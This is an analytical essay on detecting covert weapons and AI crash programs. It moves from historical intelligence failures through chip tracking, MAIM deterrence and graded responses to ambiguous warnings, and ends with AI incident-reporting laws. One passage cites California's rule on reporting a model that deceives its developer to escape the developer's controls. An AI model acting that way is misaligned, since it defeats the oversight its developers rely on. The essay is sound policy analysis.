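In July 1948 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could not build an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one in mid-1953. The CIA repeated those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test. The most probable date was nearly four years too late, somewhat less than the error of five years or more that Langan Riekhof and Lin report. Analysts knew the program existed but expected a uranium shortage to slow it. However, the Soviets were getting ore from East Germany and elsewhere in eastern Europe. They also had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it.

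The Soviet biological weapons program was much larger than Western governments believed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its program, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. American officials suspected cheating, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. The scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The program employed tens of thousands of people, but much of its equipment would have suited a vaccine factory, so analysts could not tell from photographs what the plants were for.

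American intelligence also underestimated Iraq before the Gulf War of 1991. A common estimate was that Iraq needed another five to ten years to build a nuclear bomb. When the war began, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites, but United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. Iraq had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States abandoned after the Second World War and few foreign analysts expected anyone to revive. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash program to make a single bomb within months from uranium fuel it already had.

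In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies made the opposite error, jointly judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. Some analysts had thought that aluminum tubes Iraq wanted for rockets were centrifuge parts, and a defector code-named Curveball had made up claims about mobile germ laboratories. The agencies also remembered how much of Iraq's weapons programs they had missed before 1991. A presidential commission found in 2005 that they had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. They tended to attribute missing evidence to Iraqi concealment, an extreme form of confirmation bias.

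American intelligence misjudged the timing of India's nuclear tests in May 1998. In late 1995, American satellites had photographed preparations at the Pokhran test site, and the American ambassador had used the pictures to press India to hold off. That taught Indian engineers what had given them away. In 1998 they did much of the work at night and put their equipment back by morning. American intelligence expected no test that month, and officials in Washington learned of it from India's announcement. The party that had just come to power had openly promised to make India a nuclear-weapons state. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, criticized analysts for assuming that Indian leaders would think as Americans did.

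In all the cases of underestimation, Western analysts knew or strongly suspected that a program existed but were wrong about its size, method, speed or date. A secret AI program would probably pose the same difficulty. Nobody doubts that the United States and China are both developing AI, so the uncertainty would be about how far a hidden effort had got and what it was for. These cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude any program that stayed hidden for good, and because people soon forget false alarms. In 1998, for example, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but inspectors who visited in May 1999 found mostly empty tunnels.

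### Chips

An AI program's most distinctive supplies are its chips. Analysts usually measure the chips' processing power, or compute, in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask whether inspectors could find chips that a country hid in breach of an international agreement. They start with figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

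A chip's owner can be known even when its location is not. Epoch AI had identified facilities that house only about 15 percent of the chips, or roughly 3 million. It had looked only for very large sites that it could check against public sources, so an intelligence agency could surely find more. But a company that has to obey its government could report all its purchases honestly and still conceal where the chips are and who is using them.

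Smuggling makes the count less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations allege the diversion of nearly 300,000, and the researchers estimated a total from that figure by guessing what share of smuggling comes to light. Their middle guess was 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and the volumes they sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which is reasonably close for a black market. One known buyer was an electrical appliance company, so smuggling alone is weak evidence of a crash program. But a state could collect chips from this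 market without appearing in Nvidia's sales records.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that estimates of China's total compute vary widely, and therefore urges the US government to require cloud companies to identify their customers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips more reliable than hunting for secret data centers. A state could spread one training run over many small sites, but only a few companies can make the chips. *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal under which the United States and China would license and audit chip sales together. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the proposal, estimates that the two governments could then find 98.5 percent of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips unaccounted for. No such deal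 exists, so for now a government has to estimate how many chips its rival has from sales records and spying.

Research takes far fewer chips than a full training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents per technique. Scher considers that amount effectively undetectable. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious program would eventually need a big cluster, which is much harder to hide.

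### Power and buildings

A big cluster uses a lot of electricity and needs cooling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the visible features of the largest data centers, including pale flat roofs, rows of backup generators, electrical substations and banks of large cooling fans. A building of similar size surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Satellite photographs cannot show whether a building contains chips or which chips they are.

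These signs are weaker at smaller facilities. In the table, the figures for the three smaller sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The power figure for the largest size comes from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) and includes networking and other equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Detection if nobody hides it |
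|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150–200 megawatts | Very large plant | Good |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or big chillers, odd on a small building | Mostly good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | Almost none |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts but might fail below that. The limit comes from a single program by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence, and intelligence agencies have better images, so the true limit may be lower.

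A state that deliberately hides its facilities could keep more computing power undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this range is very uncertain. Even 100,000 is small by the standards of the leading companies. According to Epoch AI, xAI alone had around 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than six times as many. A secret program that size could win the AI race only with better methods, stolen models or a lot of luck.

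One suggested hiding place is the sea floor, where the water would carry away the heat. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a leading model there on 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling looked manageable, but repairs did not. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. The operation would be easiest to spot during construction and maintenance, because only 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, and other vessels can track them. An underground site, or one disguised as a factory, is more likely. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site of either kind if its operators kept strict security. They think satellite images would be especially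 useful alongside inspections of suspect sites. Suppliers' documents could also reveal a hidden site, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips.

Electricity records could help reveal a secret data center, because data centers draw nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too, and some use hundreds of megawatts, so they could be mistaken for data centers. The local utility would also have to share its records with a foreign government, and a state can avoid the grid by running its own generators.

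A 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* proposes watching for unexplained delays in deliveries of Chinese-made generators and transformers to buyers abroad, which may mean China is keeping the equipment for its own data centers. But a worldwide building boom also causes delays. Without a way to separate the two causes, long delivery times are weak evidence of a secret program, much like the lighted office windows that the KGB monitored in Operation RYAN for signs of a planned nuclear attack.

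### Staff, secrecy and leaks

Scher estimates that only thousands to tens of thousands of people can advance AI. That is few enough for an intelligence service to notice if several dozen well-known researchers leave their jobs, stop attending conferences and move to the same remote town, though a single departure means little. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising the country's AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States. A government hiding a crash program would give that advice, but so would one worried only about spies or arrests.

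When a field normally publishes its research, sudden secrecy can be a strong sign of a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb, and he was right. The same inference is weaker for AI, because companies already hold back much of their research for commercial reasons. It would be stronger if a university group that used to publish everything stopped.

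Leaks have often exposed what satellites could not. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected in 1989, revealed more about the Biopreparat bioweapons program than years of satellite photographs had. Scher therefore ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects, and suggests offering rewards and asylum for their families. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model: it has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. But rewards also attract liars, and false claims by Curveball, an Iraqi informant, helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A leak is best treated as a reason to search a particular place for evidence that could confirm it.

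AI may weaken all three signs. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* acknowledges that a secret project would face leaks, a large workforce and conspicuous energy use, but suggests that these obstacles are probably not decisive. AI systems already do a growing share of research at the leading companies, and a program that needed 50 trusted people instead of 5,000 would have far fewer potential defectors. It would also need more chips to run its AI researchers, so its rivals would have to rely more on physical evidence.

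### When a known data center changes purpose

A state could avoid building a secret facility by ordering a commercial data center to stop running models for customers and start training a military one. Rivals would already know about the site, and its roof, fans and power lines would look the same as before. In terms of Singer's formula, outsiders would have a good estimate of the capability but almost no new evidence of intent.

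Iraq tried a similar crash program in 1990, to build a nuclear bomb using uranium from reactor fuel that international inspectors checked regularly. When they visited that November, all the fuel was still there. Iraq intended to remove it between inspections and finish the bomb before anyone could stop it, and only the war and technical problems prevented this.

The change inside a data center would be harder to see than missing fuel. Chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, but Koopmanschap and Barten explain that this traffic stays on the internal network. The external connection carries little data, and a careful operator can cut it. Power use may differ between training and answering questions, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that outsiders could use it to tell the two apart if a well-resourced state tried to fool them.

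The more promising checks require access to the data center. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the work an operator declared and compare the results. Or they could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A slow connection can carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the data that thousands of chips must exchange to train one model. Both methods depend on an agreement that no government has signed.

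Without inspectors, the best clue might come from data center customers. If a government seized 100,000 chips that were already in use, it would displace their users, which might lead to slower services, cancelled contracts or a jump in rental prices. These are weak indicators because breakdowns and surges in demand have the same effects, but they would be much harder to explain away if guards appeared at the data centers on the same day.

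Whether a warning could come in time depends largely on whether the state builds a new site or converts an existing one. A new site of 100,000 chips takes many months to build, and satellites are most useful during construction. Converting an existing site might take days. If training then took two or three months, rivals would have only that long to notice the change, agree on what it meant and act. Before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, large, visible preparations gave analysts weeks of strategic warning. A state that converted a data center could skip the equivalent preparations, because the site would already have been built during the commercial boom.

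### What does finding nothing prove?

A search that finds no secret program is still evidence, but its value depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Take an invented case in which analysts start with a 20 percent probability that a rival has a secret program. They search with satellites, electricity data and human sources, which would detect a program 50, 40 and 30 percent of the time. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss a real program is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent. Assume also that they never report a program that is not there. Bayes' theorem then gives:

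P(program, if nothing found) = (0.2 × 0.21) ÷ (0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 5 percent

This large drop depends on the assumption that the methods are independent. Koopmanschap and Barten regard satellites and electricity monitoring as independent because a building that looks ordinary may still draw unusual power. This is reasonable for a facility that nobody is hiding. But a state that wants to hide one will think of both, and an underground site with its own generators and a military staff could defeat all three methods at once. The table shows how the result changes if the methods tend to fail together.

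| Share of real programs that all the methods miss | Probability of a program after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 21 percent (independent methods) | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 18 percent |
| 100 percent (perfect concealment) | 20 percent |

Analysts who assume the detection methods fail independently, when the methods actually miss half of all programs, would report less than half the true risk. Adding a fourth method with the same blind spot would make their report look more thorough without improving it.

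The last row of the table also shows that finding nothing can never raise the probability that a program exists. Even if concealment is perfect, the probability stays the same. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a huge military complex near Beijing may hide a data center for advanced AI. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale computing there, and adds that a government running such a program would try to conceal any evidence. The possibility of concealment is a reason not to dismiss the idea, but it doesn't support it. The analysts who took missing evidence in Iraq as a sign of skillful hiding made the mistake of counting that absence as evidence.

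### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that depends on detecting secret AI crash programs. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If only one state had it, that state might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it before it succeeded.

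"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power watches the others' projects, mostly through espionage. If it sees a rival making a bid for dominance, it sabotages the project, starting with limited interference and escalating if necessary to cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centers. The prospect of sabotage should deter states from making the bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, in which each side threatened to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike before its rival has succeeded, so it needs to know how close the rival is.

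In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side could detect the other's secret crash program in time. Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress when a better algorithm can make up for having fewer of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing than its American rivals, although DeepSeek was not hiding its work. Spies might also fail to report a breakthrough in time because it came too quickly or because they had a dozen laboratories to watch. The spying itself could provoke a crisis, since an agent who can monitor a rival's research can probably steal it.

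Arnold is especially concerned about mistaken attacks. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake it for a crash program and order sabotage, and China might retaliate. Even fairly strong evidence leaves a large risk of error. If the probability of a secret program is initially 20 percent, a sign that is five times as likely to appear with such a program as without one raises it to only about 56 percent. A government that attacked on that evidence would hit an innocent project 44 percent of the time. Each side may also be tempted to strike first because it fears that the other is about to strike on equally poor evidence.

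Other critics question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone even if detection were perfect. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state which halts its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it has little reason to stop. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and harder to attribute. David Abecassis has argued that AI systems might improve themselves so quickly, within days or weeks, that rivals would have no time to respond.

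*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Governments already spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them. MAIM would add agreed steps of escalation, talks about what each side will not tolerate and, eventually, inspections. The paper adds that most forecasts allow months or years for the final stage, not days, and that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily. The threat of sabotage can also be useful without identifying a saboteur or stopping every program, because a state that fears sabotage must spend money on protection that could have gone to research.

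Hendrycks and Khoja's answer about the general danger is persuasive, but it does not solve the detection problem. The clearest limit they propose is on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. That change would happen gradually inside a known data center and might leave no outward sign. Hendrycks and Khoja would also treat a rival's decision to harden its projects against attack as confirmation of hostile intent. But a state with modest aims would do the same if its neighbors were threatening to sabotage its data centers, so the threat would make hardening weaker evidence of hostile intent.

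An attack could also push programs into secrecy. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was above ground and open to international inspectors. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, the same one that foreign intelligence badly underestimated ten years later. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, so it may still have gained some time. An attack on an AI data center could have the same mixed result, though chips are much easier to move than a reactor.

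MAIM is therefore most credible against a huge, conspicuous project whose purpose is already fairly clear. It is much weaker against a converted commercial site, and it is dangerous wherever the evidence is nearly balanced. Some researchers would rather reduce the need to strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that Washington show its rivals they would be safe even if America gained a decisive lead, which might keep them from starting a preventive war. Resilience works even if nobody detects the rival's program. Restraint would reassure only a rival that could see it, which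 would be difficult for a government that cannot tell what is happening inside a data center.

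## What can decision-makers do with an ambiguous warning?

A warning is ambiguous when the evidence is worrying but also fits harmless explanations. A government faces this when it suspects a rival of running a secret AI program but cannot see inside the rival's data centers, and an AI company with a flagged account often does too. Whether to act or wait for something clearer depends partly on why warnings usually fail. Leaders need better evidence if most warnings are too vague to act on, but more evidence will not help much if leaders tend to ignore good warnings.

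### Betts and Dahl on where warning fails

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the intelligence scholar Richard Betts argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, judgment wavers, and the reforms that follow a disaster wear off. He blamed the major failures less on analysts who missed something than on leaders who dismissed a correct estimate, as happened in Korea in 1950. Leaders also have little time to read. Even during his brief time as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts could not read every analysis relevant to his work.

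Betts doubted that reorganizing the agencies would help, because fixing one failure can cause another. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Before the 1973 war, the mistake had been to disregard raw reports because they contradicted the finished analysis. A rule that corrected either mistake would have encouraged the other. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2007), Betts still believed three decades later that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures", and he advised small reforms over sweeping ones.

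In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that were stopped. He concluded that prevention requires intelligence precise enough to act on and leaders willing to listen. In his view, the Americans lacked both at Pearl Harbor and had both six months later at Midway. Codebreakers had worked out where the Japanese fleet would attack and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, believed them and sent his carriers to lie in wait.

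Leaders often receive broad warnings but can rarely tell from them what to do. Dahl (2020), in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, points out that the American director of national intelligence warned in January 2019 of a pandemic, a year before COVID-19 spread. But the director also warned of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change in the same testimony. In the summer of 2001, American agencies reported repeatedly that al-Qaeda wanted to attack the United States, but none of their reports described the plot to hijack airliners that September.

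Dahl's best comparison is between two plots in New York in 1993. In February, Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later, others planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels, but the FBI had an informant among them and arrested them while they were mixing explosives. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Dahl points out that the same agencies had failed to stop the first attack, so how they were organized cannot explain why they stopped the second. The first bombing had made them look for other groups and take what they found seriously.

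In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and 2010. The authorities or other outsiders stopped 128 of them, 89 of which were mainly planned or aimed inside the United States. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of those 89. Intercepted communications helped in only 11, and chance encounters with the police in 8. A later report by Dahl found that ordinary law enforcement had stopped most of the unsuccessful attacks.

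An ambiguous warning can justify an investigation before there is enough evidence for an arrest. In January 2006, customers asked a New Jersey shop clerk to copy a videotape that showed men chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles. The clerk was not sure it meant anything but told the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months, then arrested the men when two of them tried to buy machine guns. A court convicted five of conspiring to kill soldiers at the Fort Dix army base. Using informants is risky because they may encourage a plot that would otherwise have faded, and defense lawyers often accuse them of doing so.

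### Why studying only failures misleads

Investigators nearly always find an ignored warning after a disaster, but showing that ignoring it caused the disaster requires a comparison with cases where disaster was averted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials ignored a general warning before 18 of 20 successful attacks and 72 of 80 foiled plots. The share is 90 percent in both groups, so ignored warnings do not explain why some attacks succeeded. If there was an informant in 60 of the foiled plots and only 2 of the successful ones, informants are a much better explanation of the difference.

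Dahl acknowledges that his collection of 176 plots has the opposite flaw, because it contains no successful attacks. Informants helped stop 74 percent of the thwarted domestic plots, but that figure would mean little if they had also been present in 74 percent of successful plots. Careless plotters are probably easier to infiltrate, so informants may be least effective against the most dangerous groups. Stanford FSI's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a project designed to avoid this selection problem by comparing failed, foiled and completed plots, 121 of them in the United States and 314 in allied countries.

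Some foiled plots may also have been false alarms. In 2002 the FBI arrested six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp the year before. They were not planning an attack at the time, and most seem to have given up violence. Dahl also cites a finding by Syracuse University researchers that only about one in five American cases against suspected international terrorists in the five years after September 2001 ended in a conviction.

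Another weakness of Dahl's theory of receptive leaders is that it attributes any rejected warning to a lack of clarity or precision in the intelligence. Burkett (2017), in a review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, objects that this makes intelligence services responsible even when they were right and nobody listened. Jamie Sculerati's review of the same book suggests that the kind of recipient also matters. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while police officers need evidence that will stand up in court and may set an ambiguous report aside. An AI company that sends the police a worrying chat log should expect that reaction.

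Betts and Dahl disagree less than they seem to, because they drew on different kinds of attack. Betts wrote mainly about wars, which take large preparations that somebody usually notices, so the failure is often the leader's. Dahl's strongest evidence comes from small plots, which outsiders may not notice without a tip. Dahl's account is therefore a better fit for an individual using AI to prepare an attack, while Betts's is a better fit for a state's crash program, particularly one in a data center that everyone can already see.

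### Ukraine, 2022

In late 2021 Russia massed troops around Ukraine for the second time that year. The first buildup, in the spring, had ended without an invasion. According to Copple, American and British intelligence warned of an attack about three months in advance. In February 2022 satellites photographed field hospitals near the border, which an army has little reason to set up if it is only bluffing.

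Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy at All Costs*, interviewed French officials about how they had interpreted the same signs. Many had thought the troops were meant to pressure Ukraine into concessions in the negotiations over its eastern regions. They expected Russia to use subversion and economic coercion, which had worked before and carried less risk. French defense officials ran war games with civilian experts, who thought a full invasion very unlikely because Russia would be unable to install a puppet government in Kyiv.

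After Russia invaded Ukraine, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in an interview that French intelligence had expected the conquest to have "a monstrous cost" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2022). They were right about the cost, since Russia failed to take Kyiv and was still fighting years later. But they wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin had made the same calculation and so would not invade. American intelligence correctly predicted the invasion but expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

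French officials also distrusted American intelligence because it had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The Americans shared conclusions with many allies but not always the sources behind them, so it was reasonable for the French to give the warning somewhat less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that French officials put the chance of an invasion at 10 percent, and thought the United States would issue such a warning 90 percent of the time if an invasion was coming and 30 percent of the time if not. The warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise the probability only to 25 percent. An official could honestly call an invasion unlikely at that point, but a 25 percent chance of a major European war is easily high enough to justify preparing for one.

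France prepared by helping to draft sanctions, and its foreign minister threatened Russia with "massive strategic consequences". France did not send weapons, partly because officials expected Ukraine to lose anyway and feared that arming it would give Putin an excuse to attack. In terms of the rule for acting, they thought the harm from responding was large and the avoidable loss was small, and they were badly wrong about the avoidable loss.

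The United States also published much of what it knew, including reports that Russia planned to stage an incident as a pretext. Russia invaded anyway on 24 February. The disclosures probably made the pretexts less convincing and helped allies agree on sanctions quickly, but they had costs for Ukraine. Its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, later said that openly preparing his people for war from October 2021 would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. Ukraine did disperse some of its aircraft and air defenses shortly before the attack, which cost far less and helped them survive the first strikes.

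### Grading the warning

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes judging a warning on three dimensions: whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether they took it seriously. Each dimension has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, and complete failure. Grading the Ukraine warning this way would preserve most of the detail that is lost by calling it a success or a failure.

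Ikani rates the American warning a success, even though it did not prevent the invasion, because the analysis was detailed and President Joe Biden's administration accepted it. The table also includes ratings for France and Germany. Those ratings are rough, since most of the intelligence is still secret.

| Government | Analysis | Communication | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Full success on the invasion itself | Full success | Full success |
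| France | Significant failure, because its services expected Russia to choose other options | Near success, because the American warning arrived in time | Moderate, with sanctions but no weapons |
| Germany | Moderate, because its foreign intelligence service became confident about two weeks before | Moderate, because it is unclear how convincingly the service told the government | Significant failure, because officials had shown little interest in discussing an invasion |

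The German case shows why even an agency's confidence is hard to judge. The head of the foreign intelligence service said afterwards that his service had expected the invasion, but he was in Kyiv when it began and had to leave by road. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, write that European intelligence services are generally smaller and less authoritative than American ones, and that many European governments are coalitions. An agency may then have to persuade several ministers from different parties. Germany had a new three-party government that winter.

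The typology is useful because it shows which part needs fixing. Better satellites would not have helped France much, since it already had the American warning. But the typology relies on hindsight. American intelligence believed that Putin would decide at the last minute whether to invade. If he had decided not to, the evidence in January would have been the same, but the American warning would have looked like a false alarm and the French judgment would have looked wise.

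### Planning without certainty

Copple once watched American military planners try to define "unambiguous warning", the clear notice of war that their plans assumed they would get. After more than 90 minutes, they agreed less than when they started. Copple proposes that commanders stop waiting for such notice and write plans that begin while the warning is still ambiguous, based on the adversary's posture and readiness to fight.

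This is good advice, but an adversary could exploit it by producing ambiguous signs on purpose. A defender who mobilizes at every such sign will soon exhaust its forces and budget. Copple does not set out which responses suit which evidence. The natural answer is to begin with steps that do little harm if the warning is false, and to require stronger evidence for harsher ones. The table applies this approach to AI-enabled attacks.

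| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Who bears a false alarm | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | One or two soft indicators | The user, who loses some privacy | Yes, if the company deletes its notes |
| Identity check | Several soft indicators, or a request for a risky capability | Honest users, especially those who need anonymity | Mostly, though the company now holds their documents |
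| Limited access | A dangerous capability and no sign of a legitimate need | Scientists and security testers who lose a tool | Yes, after an appeal |
| Faster patching | Signs that attackers can exploit a known weakness, even with no suspect | System owners, who pay for staff time and outages | Mostly |
| Referral to the police | Different kinds of evidence that a person is moving toward violence | The person reported, and their family | Rarely in full |
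| Public alert | A credible threat that people can protect themselves against | The public, businesses and anyone wrongly blamed | Only by a correction |
| Coercion, such as arrest, sanctions or sabotage | Hard indicators from independent sources | The accused, and anyone hurt by retaliation | Often not |

Mild steps can also produce evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an account has a 1 in 200 chance of belonging to an attacker, and that the company would call the police if that chance reached 1 in 100. The company asks the user to prove who they are and explain why they need the information. If 70 percent of attackers and 10 percent of innocent users fail this check, failing raises the chance to about 3.4 percent and passing lowers it to about 0.17 percent. The company can then refer the users who fail to the police and worry little about those who pass. But nearly 97 percent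 of the people it refers would still be innocent, so the police should start by talking to them rather than raiding them.

An attacker who faces a check also learns that someone is suspicious. Some will give up, and others will move to a model that nobody monitors. Quiet monitoring avoids this but lets the attacker keep getting help from the model. A company should therefore limit access first if that help would be hard to get elsewhere, and otherwise start by monitoring.

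Two rules would keep suspicion from growing or lasting without good reason. First, a harsher step should require a new kind of evidence, not just more of the same, because reviewers will find more odd remarks in any account they watch more closely. Second, each step should expire unless someone gives reasons to renew it. Otherwise a user who once wrote a violent story could remain under suspicion for years.

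Some attacks happen too fast for defenders to escalate their response gradually. The quickest break-ins of fall 2026 took less than three hours, so a bank has to decide in advance which signs will lead it to disconnect a server, and give someone the authority to do it at night. Patching should come early in any plan because defenders can do it without accusing anyone.

A government that suspects a rival of running a crash program could take similar steps, starting with more satellite coverage and better security at its own laboratories, which are useful even if the suspicion is wrong. Limits on chip sales are harsher. They hurt chipmakers and the rival country's hospitals and universities, and they may encourage the rival to make its own chips. Sabotage requires far stronger evidence.

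### Who must tell whom?

Graded responses work only if the evidence reaches someone who can use it. Several new laws require AI developers to report to governments, but nearly all apply only after something has gone wrong.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | A user's suspected plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Does not count |
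| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers to the state | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Does not count |
| The EU's AI Act | Developers of the most capable models to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident, such as a death or severe disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Does not count |
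| The EU's Digital Services Act | Online hosting services to the police or courts | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Promptly | Counts, if the crime is likely to take place |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes theft of a model or loss of control over it, if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight victims, would fall far below that threshold.

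Under one part of the definition, a developer must report a model even if it has caused no harm. This applies when the model deceives the developer to escape the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California therefore requires developers to report a model that seems to be evading them, but not a person who seems to be planning a massacre with the model's help. There are reasons for the difference, since a model has no privacy to protect and the police already deal with threats from people.

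SB 53 does provide some strategic warning. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. From this capability-based warning, officials could learn before any incident that a danger is growing.

Only the Digital Services Act clearly covers a crime that has not happened yet. If courts decide that it applies to private chatbot conversations, a reporting rule based on suspicion will cover a chatbot's European users but not its American users.

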